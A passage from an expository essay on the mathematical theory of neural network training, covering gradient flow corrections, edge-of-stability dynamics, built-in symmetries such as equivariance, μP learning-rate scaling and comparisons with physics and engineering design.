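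The effect of finite steps takes more work. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, plus smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. A training step moves them by −η∇L only. To make a continuous path match the steps, one must therefore subtract (η/2)H∇L from its velocity. Since H∇L is the gradient of |∇L|²/2, the corrected path is gradient flow on a modified loss, with the same penalty on steep regions that matters in large-batch training:

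L(w) + (η/4)|∇L(w)|²

Under this flow, a difference of squared lengths that gradient flow conserves changes at the rate η(|g₁|² − |g₂|²), where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the two groups of weights. In the two-weight network this rate is −ηg²Q, which agrees with the exact factor above over one step of duration η. For weights followed by batch normalization, the same formula gives the steady growth in length that Sadrtdinov and colleagues used in their gas law.

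Kunin and colleagues tested the corrected equations on VGG-16, an image network with millions of weights. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs with a learning rate of η = 0.1, a batch size of 256 and several strengths of weight decay. The calculated curves nearly matched the measured ones for all three kinds of quantity. In the version with batch normalization, the theory covers 12,751 combinations of weights.

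The agreement is only partly a prediction. The theory can predict sums of weights before training, because their whole curve follows from the initial value and λ. The formulas for squared lengths require the sizes of the gradients throughout training, which Kunin and colleagues had to take from the run itself. These formulas explain how the gradients change the lengths of the weights, but they don't predict the gradients.

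When training uses momentum, the theory predicts that the sum of a set of softmax weights will behave like a mass on a spring with friction, where weight decay acts as the spring. With the usual momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, the friction is too strong for the sum to oscillate. But with β = 0.99 and weight decay of λ = 0.005, the theory predicts oscillation, and the sums in VGG-16 oscillated as calculated.

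### Solutions selected by noise

Minibatch noise also breaks the conservation laws, and it can continue to do so after the full-data gradient has vanished. In the two-weight network, each minibatch's loss still depends only on the product w₁w₂, so a step on minibatch B multiplies Q by 1 − η²g_B², where g_B is the derivative of that loss with respect to w₁w₂. At a minimum of the training loss, g_B averages to zero over minibatches, but g_B² does not. If the average of g_B² is 0.01 and η = 0.1, Q shrinks by 0.01% per step and halves about every 6,900 steps. Full-data gradient descent would stop at the minimum and leave the remaining imbalance in place, whereas SGD gradually removes it.

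*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) generalizes this result to a broad family of continuous symmetries. Along each symmetry, noise moves the weights toward a point called the noise equilibrium, where the gradient noise in the different groups of weights balances. This point does not depend on the initial weights. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) relates the direction of the drift to how the total gradient noise changes along the symmetry. In the two-weight network, the total noise is proportional to w₁² + w₂². When the product of the weights is fixed and positive, this sum is smallest when the weights are equal.

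In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang describe such drifts as entropic forces. In physics, an entropic force comes from the number of available states and not from a slope in the energy. For example, a stretched polymer pulls back because it has more ways to be coiled than straight. For networks, Ziyin and his coauthors use the modified loss. If one calculates the penalty for each minibatch and then averages, it becomes

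(η/4) · (|∇L|² + tr(C)/B)

where tr(C), the sum of the diagonal entries of C, is the total noise of a single example. The second term remains at a minimum of L, and its slope pushes the weights along a valley floor where the training loss is level. They compare the resulting balance of gradients between parts of a network to the equal energies of the equipartition theorem.

*Neural Thermodynamics* claims in its abstract that these forces break continuous symmetries and preserve discrete ones. Swapping two neurons, a discrete symmetry, leaves the penalty unchanged, and rescaling a neuron, a continuous one, usually changes it. But rotating the hidden layer of a linear network is also a continuous symmetry, and it leaves the length of every gradient the same, so this penalty can't break it. The abstract also claims that the balance explains why different networks learn similar representations.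 That explanation applies to trained networks only if the balance has time to form. In the example above, the imbalance took thousands of steps to halve. If the network fits every training example, the noise disappears and the remaining imbalance stays.

Gradient noise makes the quantity that would otherwise be conserved drift, and researchers can calculate this drift from the noise. Accounting for it makes the method work again for constant small learning rates, but also changes the conclusion, because the initial weights no longer determine the solution.

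### Where small corrections fail

The modified loss assumes that the gradient changes only slightly during a step. For the one-dimensional quadratic loss hw²/2, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The table compares this factor, at η = 0.1, with the factors from the two continuous equations over the same time.

| Curvature h | Actual step | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
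| 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 15 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 21 | −1.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

When ηh exceeds 1, the weight jumps over the minimum at every step, which no one-dimensional flow down a slope can do. The steps diverge when h exceeds 2/η = 20. At h = 21, the distance from the minimum grows 117-fold in 50 steps, while both continuous equations predict rapid convergence.

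*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that full-data training moves toward this threshold on its own. The largest curvature of the loss rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate η of 0.01. The weights then begin to oscillate along the steepest direction, but training neither diverges nor stalls. Instead, the curvature hovers near 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate makes the curvature rise again until it reaches the new threshold. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the loss goes up and down from step to step during this phase but falls in the long run. Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

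The oscillation stays bounded because the curvature of a network's loss varies with the weights, which a quadratic loss cannot capture. If h(w) is the largest curvature and the weights swing between +x and −x along the corresponding direction, the restoring forces at the two ends cancel, but the average gradient contains an extra term, (x²/2)∇h. The oscillation therefore pushes the weights toward lower curvature. Once h falls below 2/η, the swings die down and ordinary descent raises the curvature again.

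### Central flows

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) turns this mechanism into a differential equation for the average path of the weights. When one direction is at the edge, the equation is

dw/dt = −∇L − (σ²/2)∇h

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The equation leaves out the individual swings and keeps their average effect. To find σ², one requires that h stay at 2/η, so that the two terms on the right have opposite effects on the curvature. This gives

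σ² = −2(∇h · ∇L)/|∇h|²

Below the edge, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. If several directions reach the edge together, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

In experiments, central flows accurately predicted the long-term paths of small networks. The 2024 paper lists several limits. Solving the equations takes too much computation for anything but small networks on small datasets. The flows are less accurate at high learning rates, work better for squared error than for cross-entropy, and may fail for networks with max(0, z) neurons, whose slopes change abruptly.

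Holding h exactly at 2/η is also a simplification, because in real training the curvature overshoots the threshold and then oscillates around it before settling. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot by giving the size of the swings its own equation, which makes that size lag behind the curvature. On a convolutional network with squared error, both flows matched the measured loss. In weight space, though, they stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, so their agreement with each other does not show that they follow gradient descent's path.

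### Conservation laws at the edge

The formula for the total loss of Q has 2 − ηh in its denominator, so it gives no finite answer at the edge. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) derives a sum of similar terms, one for each direction of curvature, for deep networks of max(0, z) neurons without biases. Medeiros finds that this sum applies only below the edge. Beyond it, motion in one direction strongly affects motion in the others, so one can't calculate their contributions separately and add them up.

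Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, use central flows to calculate the drift there. In the two-weight network, the oscillation always reduces the imbalance. Suppose the target product is 1 and η = 0.5, so that the threshold is 4. The solution that gradient flow reaches from (2, 0) has a curvature of 4.47, and gradient descent cannot settle there. It can settle only at solutions with

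|Q| ≤ 2√(1/η² − 1) ≈ 3.46

The drift stops once the oscillation stops. In the three runs that Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis report, Q ended right at this kind of limit instead of falling to zero. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), which studies gradient descent as a sequence of finite steps, also finds that oscillations shrink the imbalance and lead to flatter solutions.

In a linear network with two hidden neurons and three conservation laws, only one direction in weight space became unstable, so only one combination of the three conserved quantities drifted at any moment. That combination changed during training, and no fixed combination stayed constant over the whole run. For a network with three max(0, z) neurons, the formula correctly gave the initial drift of each neuron's conserved quantity. But the formula assumes that no neuron switches on or off during a swing, and in longer runs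 this failed within ten steps.

Central flows thus repair the continuous-time description for small, smooth networks trained on the full dataset. Large networks trained on minibatches are harder to describe, because noise and oscillation act on the same weights at once. Work on this has begun, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) cites studies of the edge of stability for SGD, momentum and Adam.

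## Symmetries chosen by designers

The conservation laws of training come from changes to the weights that leave the outputs the same. Networks can also have symmetries that act on their inputs. For example, if the cat in a photograph moves three pixels to the right, a network that outlines cats should move its outline by the same amount. Physicists explain a great deal with the symmetries they find in nature, but it is less obvious that a symmetry that an engineer put into a network can explain anything about it.

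### Symmetries as constraints on laws

Newton's law of gravitation, for example, has a symmetry. The force between two bodies on a line is Gm₁m₂/(x₁ − x₂)². Moving both bodies by the same distance ε leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so the force stays the same.

Physicists used to start from the laws and notice the symmetries later. Gross (1995), in *Symmetry in Physics*, points out that Maxwell's equations of 1865 had two important symmetries that nobody fully appreciated for 40 years or more. In 1905 Einstein started from a symmetry instead. He required the laws to be the same for all observers in uniform relative motion, and used this to restrict what the laws could be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003), Eugene Wigner saw this as the point after which it became natural to derive laws from symmetries. Wigner described a hierarchy of three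 levels, named in the title of his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963). In this hierarchy, laws explain events, and symmetries, which are properties of the laws, explain the form of those laws.

Physicists have also used symmetries to predict particles that nobody had observed. In 1962 they predicted the Omega-minus particle from a gap in a symmetry classification of known particles. A 1967 theory, built on a symmetry that unified two forces, predicted the W and Z particles, which experimenters found in 1983.

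Philosophers disagree about why symmetries have this power. *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries* (Hicks, 2018) describes Marc Lange's view that symmetries are metalaws, which the laws themselves must obey. Lange distinguishes metalaws from byproducts of the laws by asking what would have happened if the laws had been different. No force in nature weakens as the cube of distance, but one could have, so its absence is a byproduct. If such a force had existed, it would still have acted the same way everywhere, so the symmetry between places is a metalaw. Hicks replies that symmetries are ordinary generalizations about physical systems. They summarize which differences, such as the location of an isolated system, do not affect its behavior. *How to Be Humean about Symmetries* (Friend, 2021) mentions another dispute, over whether certain kinds of symmetry describe something real or are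 only redundancies in how physicists write their theories.

Lange and Hicks agree that the symmetries of motion and position are facts about nature. When an engineer builds a symmetry into a network, the network has that symmetry whether or not nature does.

### Convolution

The property in the cat example is called equivariance. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, define it for a function f and a set of transformations g:

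f(g · x) = g · f(x)

In words, transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. Invariance is the special case in which the output, such as the label "cat", does not change.

Suppose a layer turns a grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels into another image of the same size. Each output pixel y_i is a weighted sum of the input pixels:

y_i = the sum of W_ij x_j over all pixels j

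With 1,024 pixels on each side, a full layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Now require that shifting the input by any displacement s shifts the output by s. To avoid edges for the moment, let the image wrap around, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. The requirement holds for every image only if

W_(i+s)(j+s) = W_ij

A weight can therefore depend only on the displacement from i to j. There are 1,024 possible displacements, so only 1,024 weights remain, and the layer applies the same pattern of weights at every position. This operation is a convolution, and by the same argument, every linear, shift-equivariant layer is a convolution.

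Engineers usually go further and let each output pixel depend only on a 3 by 3 neighborhood, which leaves a filter with 9 weights. This second restriction is locality, and it is not a symmetry. The two restrictions can be separated:

| Layer | Weights |
|---|---|
| Full | 1,048,576 |
| Every output pixel has its own 3 by 3 filter | 9,216 |
| Shift-equivariant, any distance | 1,024 |
| Shift-equivariant with one 3 by 3 filter | 9 |

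Symmetry reduces the number of weights by a factor of 1,024, and locality reduces it by a further factor of 114, so explaining why convolutional networks need few weights requires both.

Physicists use symmetry in the same way to classify particles. In 1939 Wigner listed the ways a particle's states can transform under the symmetries of space and time, and each way corresponds to a possible type of particle. The argument about W_ij lists the layers that the symmetry allows, and it works whether the symmetry comes from nature or from an engineer.

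### Borders and downsampling

Real images do not wrap around, and most convolutional networks treat the pixels beyond the border as zeros. A filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbors therefore turns a row of five equally bright pixels, 1 1 1 1 1, into 2 3 3 3 2. If the row shows part of a long white wall, moving the camera sideways leaves the input unchanged, so an equivariant layer would have to give the same output at every position. The zeros lower the values at the ends, so this layer is not exactly equivariant, and its output reveals where the border is.

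With a 3 by 3 filter on a 32 by 32 image, one layer has 124 such border pixels, or 12% of the image. The effect spreads inward by one pixel per layer. After ten layers, it can reach 880 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving only the central 12 by 12 square unaffected.

Downsampling breaks translation symmetry everywhere in the image. Many networks shrink the image between layers, for example by keeping every second pixel. If a layer keeps the first, third and fifth pixels of the row 0 0 1 0 0 0, the result is 0 1 0. Moving the bright pixel one place to the right gives 0 0 0 1 0 0, and the result is 0 0 0, so the bright pixel disappears. Moving it two places gives the result 0 0 1, as equivariance requires. After one such reduction, the network is equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels, and after three, only to shifts by multiples of eight.

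Blurring the image first reduces the failure. If each pixel becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's, the original row shrinks to 0 ½ 0 and the row shifted by one place shrinks to 0 ¼ ¼. The two results have the same total brightness, but their patterns still differ.

Other symmetries fit a pixel grid less well than shifts do. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2019) describes a convolution that is equivariant to scaling for continuous images but may not be exactly equivariant for pixel images. In tests on photographs, using random weights, the equivariance error grew when the images shrank by more than a factor of 16.

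### Leaving the symmetry out

AlphaFold is the best-known system whose designers removed a geometric symmetry. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, attaches a reference frame to each amino acid. These frames turn with the protein, so positions measured relative to them stay the same. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, no longer relies on the frames. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, the part that generates the structure works directly on atomic coordinates, starting from random positions and gradually removing the noise. These coordinates change when the molecule turns, so the network has to learn from its training data that a rotated molecule is the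 same molecule. A review, *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology*, comments that the new structure module abandons almost everything people believed had made AlphaFold 2 successful.

The change shows that a network can succeed at a task with a rotation symmetry without having that symmetry built in. It does not show that the symmetry was useless, because AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, for which frames designed for amino acids are unsuitable, and its designers changed how it generates structures at the same time.

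Brehmer and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained two transformers to predict how rigid objects fall and collide, given their positions at two moments. One was standard, and the other was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. The researchers made the two as similar as they could in other respects. For example, both treated the pieces of each object's surface as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid whole.

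With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the standard one at every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. According to the fitted formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The saving may be smaller in practice. Training times for the same nominal number of operations differed by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. The largest budget was a millionth of that used for the largest language models of the time.

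The equivariant network's lead was much larger when data were scarce. But with data augmentation (random rotations, shifts and reflections of the training examples), the standard transformer did as well as the equivariant one after thousands of epochs.

### Does the advantage grow with scale?

In the experiments of Brehmer and colleagues, the loss fell as a power of computation with similar exponents for both networks, 0.268 without the symmetry and 0.236 with it. The confidence intervals overlap, so the experiments gave no sign that the advantage grows with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that it does grow for networks trained on up to 34 million molecular structures. These networks predict a molecule's energy, which stays the same when the molecule rotates, and the forces on its atoms, which rotate with it. The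 table gives their measured exponents and the increase in computation each implies for halving the loss.

| Network | Treatment of rotations | Exponent | Computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | None built in | 0.142 | 130 times as much |
| EGNN | Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotations leave unchanged | 0.255 | 15 times |
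| eSEN | Equivariant, using more complex geometric quantities | 0.403 | 6 times |

Symmetry alone cannot explain these differences, because the last three networks all respect rotations. EGNN, which adds the symmetry in its simplest form, raised the exponent by only 0.03. The larger improvements came from networks that also represent geometry in more detail. Within eSEN, allowing more complex geometric quantities made the loss fall faster, although the simpler version was already equivariant. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, though they also differ in task and type of network.

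A smaller input space does not explain the result either. The positions of n atoms take 3n numbers, and rotations account for only three of them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that explaining the change in exponent will require new theory.

They also tried to teach the plain network the symmetry by adding a penalty computed from five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This multiplied the training compute by six and left the exponent unchanged. When they trained on only 1% of the data for 100 epochs, augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the exponent to 0.14, but did not raise it further. In this task, augmentation made up for missing data but did not provide the other advantages of the equivariant networks.

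A learned symmetry also comes without a guarantee. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tests networks on images in which individual objects change size. Training on such images made the predictions more consistent but not reliably equivariant, even when the training loss included the equivariance error itself. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) treats equivariance as a matter of degree. For a layer with weight matrix W, it measures

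|W(g · x) − g · (Wx)| / (|W| |x|)

which is zero for exact equivariance and does not change if someone rescales the weights or the input.

### What the designer's choice explains

Suppose a network has to predict where a ball will be one second after it is released. The network is equivariant to rotations about the ball's center, and its only input is the ball. Because the ball looks the same from every direction, equivariance requires the predicted displacement to stay the same under every rotation. Only a displacement of zero does, so the network predicts that the ball will hover, whatever its weights and however many falling balls it was trained on. Brehmer and colleagues avoided this problem by including the direction of gravity in the input and rotating it along with the scene.

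Physicists also argue from symmetry. In 1894 Pierre Curie proposed that the symmetries of a cause must reappear in its effects, which lets a physicist rule out some effects without solving any equations. The network's symmetry explains what it can represent and why it fails to predict the fall. When the symmetry suits the task, it also explains why the network needs fewer examples, since what the network learns from one example applies to all its rotated copies.

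An equivariant network's predictions are right partly because its designer built in a symmetry and partly because the task has that symmetry. Building in a symmetry is not enough for success, as the hovering ball shows, and AlphaFold 3 shows that it isn't necessary either.

Sometimes the right symmetry depends on how widely engineers want to use the network. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains a network to help draw samples from a family of probability distributions. Making the method equivariant to changes of scale improved its performance on modified families but lowered it somewhat on the training family. The paper suggests that the version without the symmetry learned the typical scale of the training family, which improves performance on that family but worsens it on others.

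We can also apply Lange's test to a network by treating the function it learns as the law. With different training data, the network would have learned a different function, but a convolutional layer would still have been shift-equivariant. The built-in symmetry therefore constrains what training can produce, much as a metalaw constrains laws. A symmetry learned from augmented data resembles a byproduct, because it depends on the weights that training happened to reach, and further training on other data could remove it. The comparison holds only while the design stays fixed, since the built-in symmetry would not exist if the engineers had chosen a design without it.

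### Physical symmetries that are not fundamental

One could object that the contrast with physics is too sharp, because many physical symmetries are not fixed by fundamental law. Some are approximate and hold only under certain conditions. Others are what Steven Weinberg called accidental. A low-energy theory leaves out very heavy particles, whose effects at those energies are small, and it can have symmetries that the deeper theory lacks.

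Symmetries can also emerge from many small events. A particle that hops at random on a square grid can move in only four directions, but after many hops its probability distribution is nearly circularly symmetric. A crystal resembles a network with downsampling in that it is unchanged only by shifts that match the spacing of its atoms.

A symmetry need not be fundamental to explain something. Because the cloud is circular, a physicist can calculate how far the particle spreads in every direction from its spread in one. A symmetry chosen by an engineer supports the same kind of reasoning. If a shared filter detects vertical edges in one part of an image, a researcher can infer that it detects them elsewhere, apart from border effects. It also doesn't matter that someone chose the symmetry when researchers use it to classify the functions a network can learn, count its independent weights or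 rule out certain outputs. These methods require only that the symmetry holds, or that its error is small enough to ignore.

Inferring an unknown law requires more, because the symmetry must also hold in cases that nobody has examined. A physicist who saw only the circular cloud might wrongly conclude that each hop is equally likely to go in any direction. Physicists made this kind of mistake with mirror symmetry. They had expected it to hold for all forces, but in 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed that it might not hold for the weak interaction, and experiments confirmed that it does not.

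This kind of inference does not work for networks when the only evidence is a symmetry built into the network. AlphaFold 3 did not have to keep the frames used in AlphaFold 2, and an equivariant network gives symmetric predictions even when the data are not symmetric. Researchers have to test the task itself for symmetry, for example by rotating a real or simulated experiment and checking whether the result rotates too. Comparing networks with and without the symmetry gives weaker evidence. If the equivariant network does better on new data, that supports the symmetry, but a tie does not count against it, because the other network may have learned the symmetry from the data.

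## Networks as designed objects

Engineers choose a network's size, training rule and learning rate as well as its symmetries, and they change these choices whenever something else works better. One could object that this rules out a physics of networks, because physicists study what nature has fixed, such as the charge of the electron, which is the same for every electron and does not change over time.

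In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist Herbert Simon (not the Simon of the learning mechanics proposal) describes an artifact as an interface between an inner environment, its own substance and organization, and an outer environment, the surroundings in which it operates. The artifact serves its purpose if the two suit each other. A clock that withstands being knocked about will work as a ship's chronometer, and one that doesn't can still be used on a mantelpiece. For a network, the inner environment includes the layers, the weights and the training rule, and the outer environment includes the data.

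A network's inner environment still follows mathematical laws even though people choose it. People also choose the pressure in a gas cylinder, and the gas law covers every choice because pressure is one of its variables. A theory of networks can likewise treat width or learning rate as a variable and calculate the effect of each choice.

### How the learning rate should depend on width

The best-developed example concerns width, the number n of neurons in a layer. Take a network with one hidden layer whose neurons have activities a₁, …, a_n of about 1 or −1, and whose output is

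f = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_na_n

Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to f. One gradient step changes each output weight v_i by −ηg·a_i, so the output changes by

−ηg · (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_n²) ≈ −ηgn

At a fixed learning rate, increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 therefore makes the change 100 times larger. With squared error, g is the error, so the step multiplies the error by 1 − ηn. If η = 0.01, one step removes the error at width 100 but multiplies it by −99 at width 10,000. Dividing this learning rate by n makes the step multiply the error by the same factor at every width.

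The initial weights have random signs, so most of the terms in f cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Initial weights of size 1/√n are therefore small enough to keep the output near 1. The updates need the stronger factor 1/n because they all move the output in the same direction, so their effects add instead of cancelling.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of such rules for every layer. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) describes its aim as keeping both the activities and their changes independent of width. With Adam, each hidden layer needs a learning rate proportional to 1/n, because its neurons add up n inputs. The embedding layer looks up a list of n numbers for each token and adds nothing up, so its learning rate can stay the same.

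### Frozen and learned features

The size of the output weights still decides between the two infinite-width limits mentioned earlier, one in which the hidden neurons barely change and one in which they adapt to the data. Suppose that n = 10,000 and that the learning rate for the hidden neurons' incoming weights makes the output change by about 1 per step:

| | Output weights of size 1/√n | Output weights of size 1/n |
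|---|---|---|
| Size of each output weight | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Typical initial output | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in each hidden neuron's activity | 0.01 | 1 |
| Resulting change in the output | 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 | 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1 |

In the first column, 10,000 tiny, coordinated shifts add up to the change in the output. Each shift shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the features (what the hidden neurons respond to) stay fixed in the limit. In the second column, each neuron changes by the same amount at any width. Simon and colleagues report that, in the framework from which μP comes, every way of scaling with width leads to one of these two limits, unless it makes the network diverge or leaves it unchanged. μP leads to the second limit, in which the network learns features.

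They compare the two regimes to a material springing back after a small force and a material staying deformed after a larger one. The difference also appears at finite width. In an experiment they reproduce, a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. Multiplying the larger network's output by 0.1 made its neurons' incoming weights grow and cluster around the three target directions. When the factor was 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

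Physicists also choose how their models scale. In a mean-field magnet, every spin interacts with every other spin. If each pair has a coupling of fixed strength J, the pull on each spin in an aligned magnet is proportional to the number of spins N, so doubling N doubles the temperature at which the magnet loses its order. Physicists therefore divide J by N, which keeps this temperature fixed as N grows and lets the infinite-N limit exist. If the couplings have random signs, as in a spin glass, they divide by √N instead. The factors 1/N and 1/√N match those for a network's updates and its initial weights, respectively, and for the same reason.

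The couplings in a real magnet don't weaken as the number of atoms grows, so the factor 1/N appears only in the model. But engineers can build the factor 1/n into a real network, so in this respect a network can match its idealized theory more closely than a magnet can.

### Tests of learning-rate transfer

If each step has the same effect at every width, the best learning rate should also be the same at every width, and engineers can find it on a small network. In a transformer test shown by Simon and colleagues, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under μP. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that several language models with published training recipes used variants of μP, and that Llama 4 used a related internal method.

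Theory supports learning rate transfer only in simple cases. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) treats linear networks, and the general argument assumes that width grows while the number of training steps stays fixed. In practice, engineers train larger models for longer. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, if engineers keep the amount of text per parameter fixed, the number of steps grows as the square of the width.

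Kosson and colleagues found a more specific failure. They write the relative change in a layer's output as the relative change in its weights times an alignment ratio. This ratio measures how much better the weight update lines up with the layer's inputs than the weights do. μP assumes the ratio grows as √n, as it does when the weights are random and the updates line up perfectly. It therefore makes the relative weight changes a quarter as large in a network 16 times as wide.

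When Kosson's group trained LLaMA-type language models with up to a billion parameters, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, the smaller updates made a wide network's features change too slowly compared with a narrow one's. Kosson and colleagues trace the failure to large batches. An update computed from a single example points along that example's input, but an update computed from many examples lines up only partly with each input.

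Weight decay can correct for this. Under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the gradient steps lengthen the weights and the decay shortens them until the two balance, much as in the gas law for scale-invariant networks. The relative size of an update then settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. If μP divides η by 16, multiplying λ by 16 keeps this value the same at both widths. In the experiments, learning rates transferred well when the researchers scaled λ this way and poorly when they left it unchanged. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's scaling matters mainly at the start of training, where it acts like a warmup period of lower learning rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites other work with a similar conclusion.

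Kalra and Barkeshli tested which of μP's rules are necessary. They trained GPT-style models with widths from 128 to 2,048, using all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard set of rules. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from how it sets the embedding layer's learning rate. The standard rules divide that rate by n, as they do for every other layer, and this made training unstable. Without that division, the standard rules worked about as well as μP. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between combinations may be due to chance.

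This result is consistent with the calculation for the two-layer network, because the standard rules in the comparison already divided the hidden layers' learning rates by n. It also agrees with the theory's reason for treating the embedding layer differently. But it casts doubt on the need for μP's other rules, such as smaller initial weights in the last layer.

Kalra and Barkeshli found that the most stable variants transferred well without weight decay, which seems to conflict with the study by Kosson and colleagues. But Kosson and colleagues also observed that without decay the weights keep growing until the relative updates become similar at all widths, which may explain why transfer can still work.

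Changing a network's architecture can stop learning rates from transferring. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer design called nGPT showed no transfer until the researchers derived new scaling rules for it. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether learning rates transfer between networks of different depths. μP has therefore needed changes, and each new design may need its own.

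### Power laws without a critical point

Design causes more trouble for theories that assume a system is typical. Physicists often average over all configurations with the same density or coupling strength, since nearly all behave alike. But designers look for the rare configurations that work better.

Carlson and Doyle illustrate this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model forest on a square grid. Each site is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average fraction of sites that still hold a tree afterward.

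If the trees stand at random, connected clusters stay small until the density approaches a critical value of about 0.59. At that density, clusters of all sizes appear, and fire sizes follow a power law. At much higher densities, nearly all the trees are connected, and one spark usually burns most of the forest.

Carlson and Doyle then planted trees one at a time, always where the next tree would raise the expected yield most, given where sparks were likely to land. On a grid of 32 by 32 sites, this gave yields above 0.9. The trees formed compact patches separated by firebreaks, and nothing special happened at the critical density. Fire sizes still followed a power law over a range of densities.

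*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives this power law. Where sparks land with probability density p, a patch of area s loses an average of ps per unit of area to fire. Its firebreak cost per unit of area is proportional to 1/√s, because a larger patch has less border for its size. The sum of the fire loss and the firebreak cost is smallest when s is proportional to p^(−2/3), so the best patches are 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. If sparks follow a Gaussian distribution, the probability of a fire larger than s falls as s^(−3/2).

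The exponent differs from both the value of about −1/2 in real forests and the −1 in Carlson and Doyle's simulations. The power law also depends on the designer's goal. Newman and colleagues show that a designer who gives extra weight to disasters can make very large fires much rarer, while the yield in their example falls only from 0.904 to 0.888. Network training resembles the original design in this respect, because the training loss is a plain average over examples.

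An optimized forest is fragile in ways that a random one is not. One extra tree in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next patch. If sparks start landing uniformly, the large patches in formerly safe areas burn often. Carlson and Doyle see the same combination of robustness to expected problems and sensitivity to unexpected ones in power grids, computer networks and living things. They didn't study neural networks, so their model is a reason to be careful about inference, not evidence that trained networks are fragile in this way.

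A power law in a network's weights, gradients or errors is thus not enough to show that the network is near a critical point. Carlson and Doyle suggest a better test, which is to replace the specially arranged parts of a system with random ones and see whether its behavior changes radically. For example, shuffling the trained weights within each layer preserves their distribution but normally ruins the network's accuracy, so a theory based only on this distribution cannot explain the accuracy.

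Before training, the weights are random, so calculations for typical random networks are well justified. After training, these calculations must include at least some of the structure that training selected. The equilibrium theory of grokking does this by tracking how closely each neuron's weights align with the target direction.

Design can shift the thresholds that physicists use to classify behavior, such as the Reynolds number at which flow in a pipe becomes turbulent. Carlson and Doyle point out that flow in a straight, smooth pipe can stay laminar up to a Reynolds number of 100,000, while in rough, twisting pipes it becomes turbulent below 1,000. Slight roughness or vibration can make flow in the smooth pipe turbulent at a lower Reynolds number.

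### Steam engines and their theory

Simon and colleagues answer the broader worry about artifacts with two precedents. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat and work, and the engines helped motivate thermodynamics, which explains much more than engines. People also developed aircraft largely by trial and error, and the aerodynamic theory that followed improved aircraft and helped explain how birds fly.

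These cases show that artifacts can lead to lasting theory, but they are two well-known successes. Herbert Simon describes a less encouraging case, the design of time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once. The engineers had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most of their designs had serious deficiencies at first, and most predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate".

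Thermodynamics lasted through changes in engine design because its main results don't depend on how an engine works. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that the temperatures an engine runs between limit its efficiency. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at 450 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most a third of that heat into work, whether it uses steam or air, pistons or a turbine.

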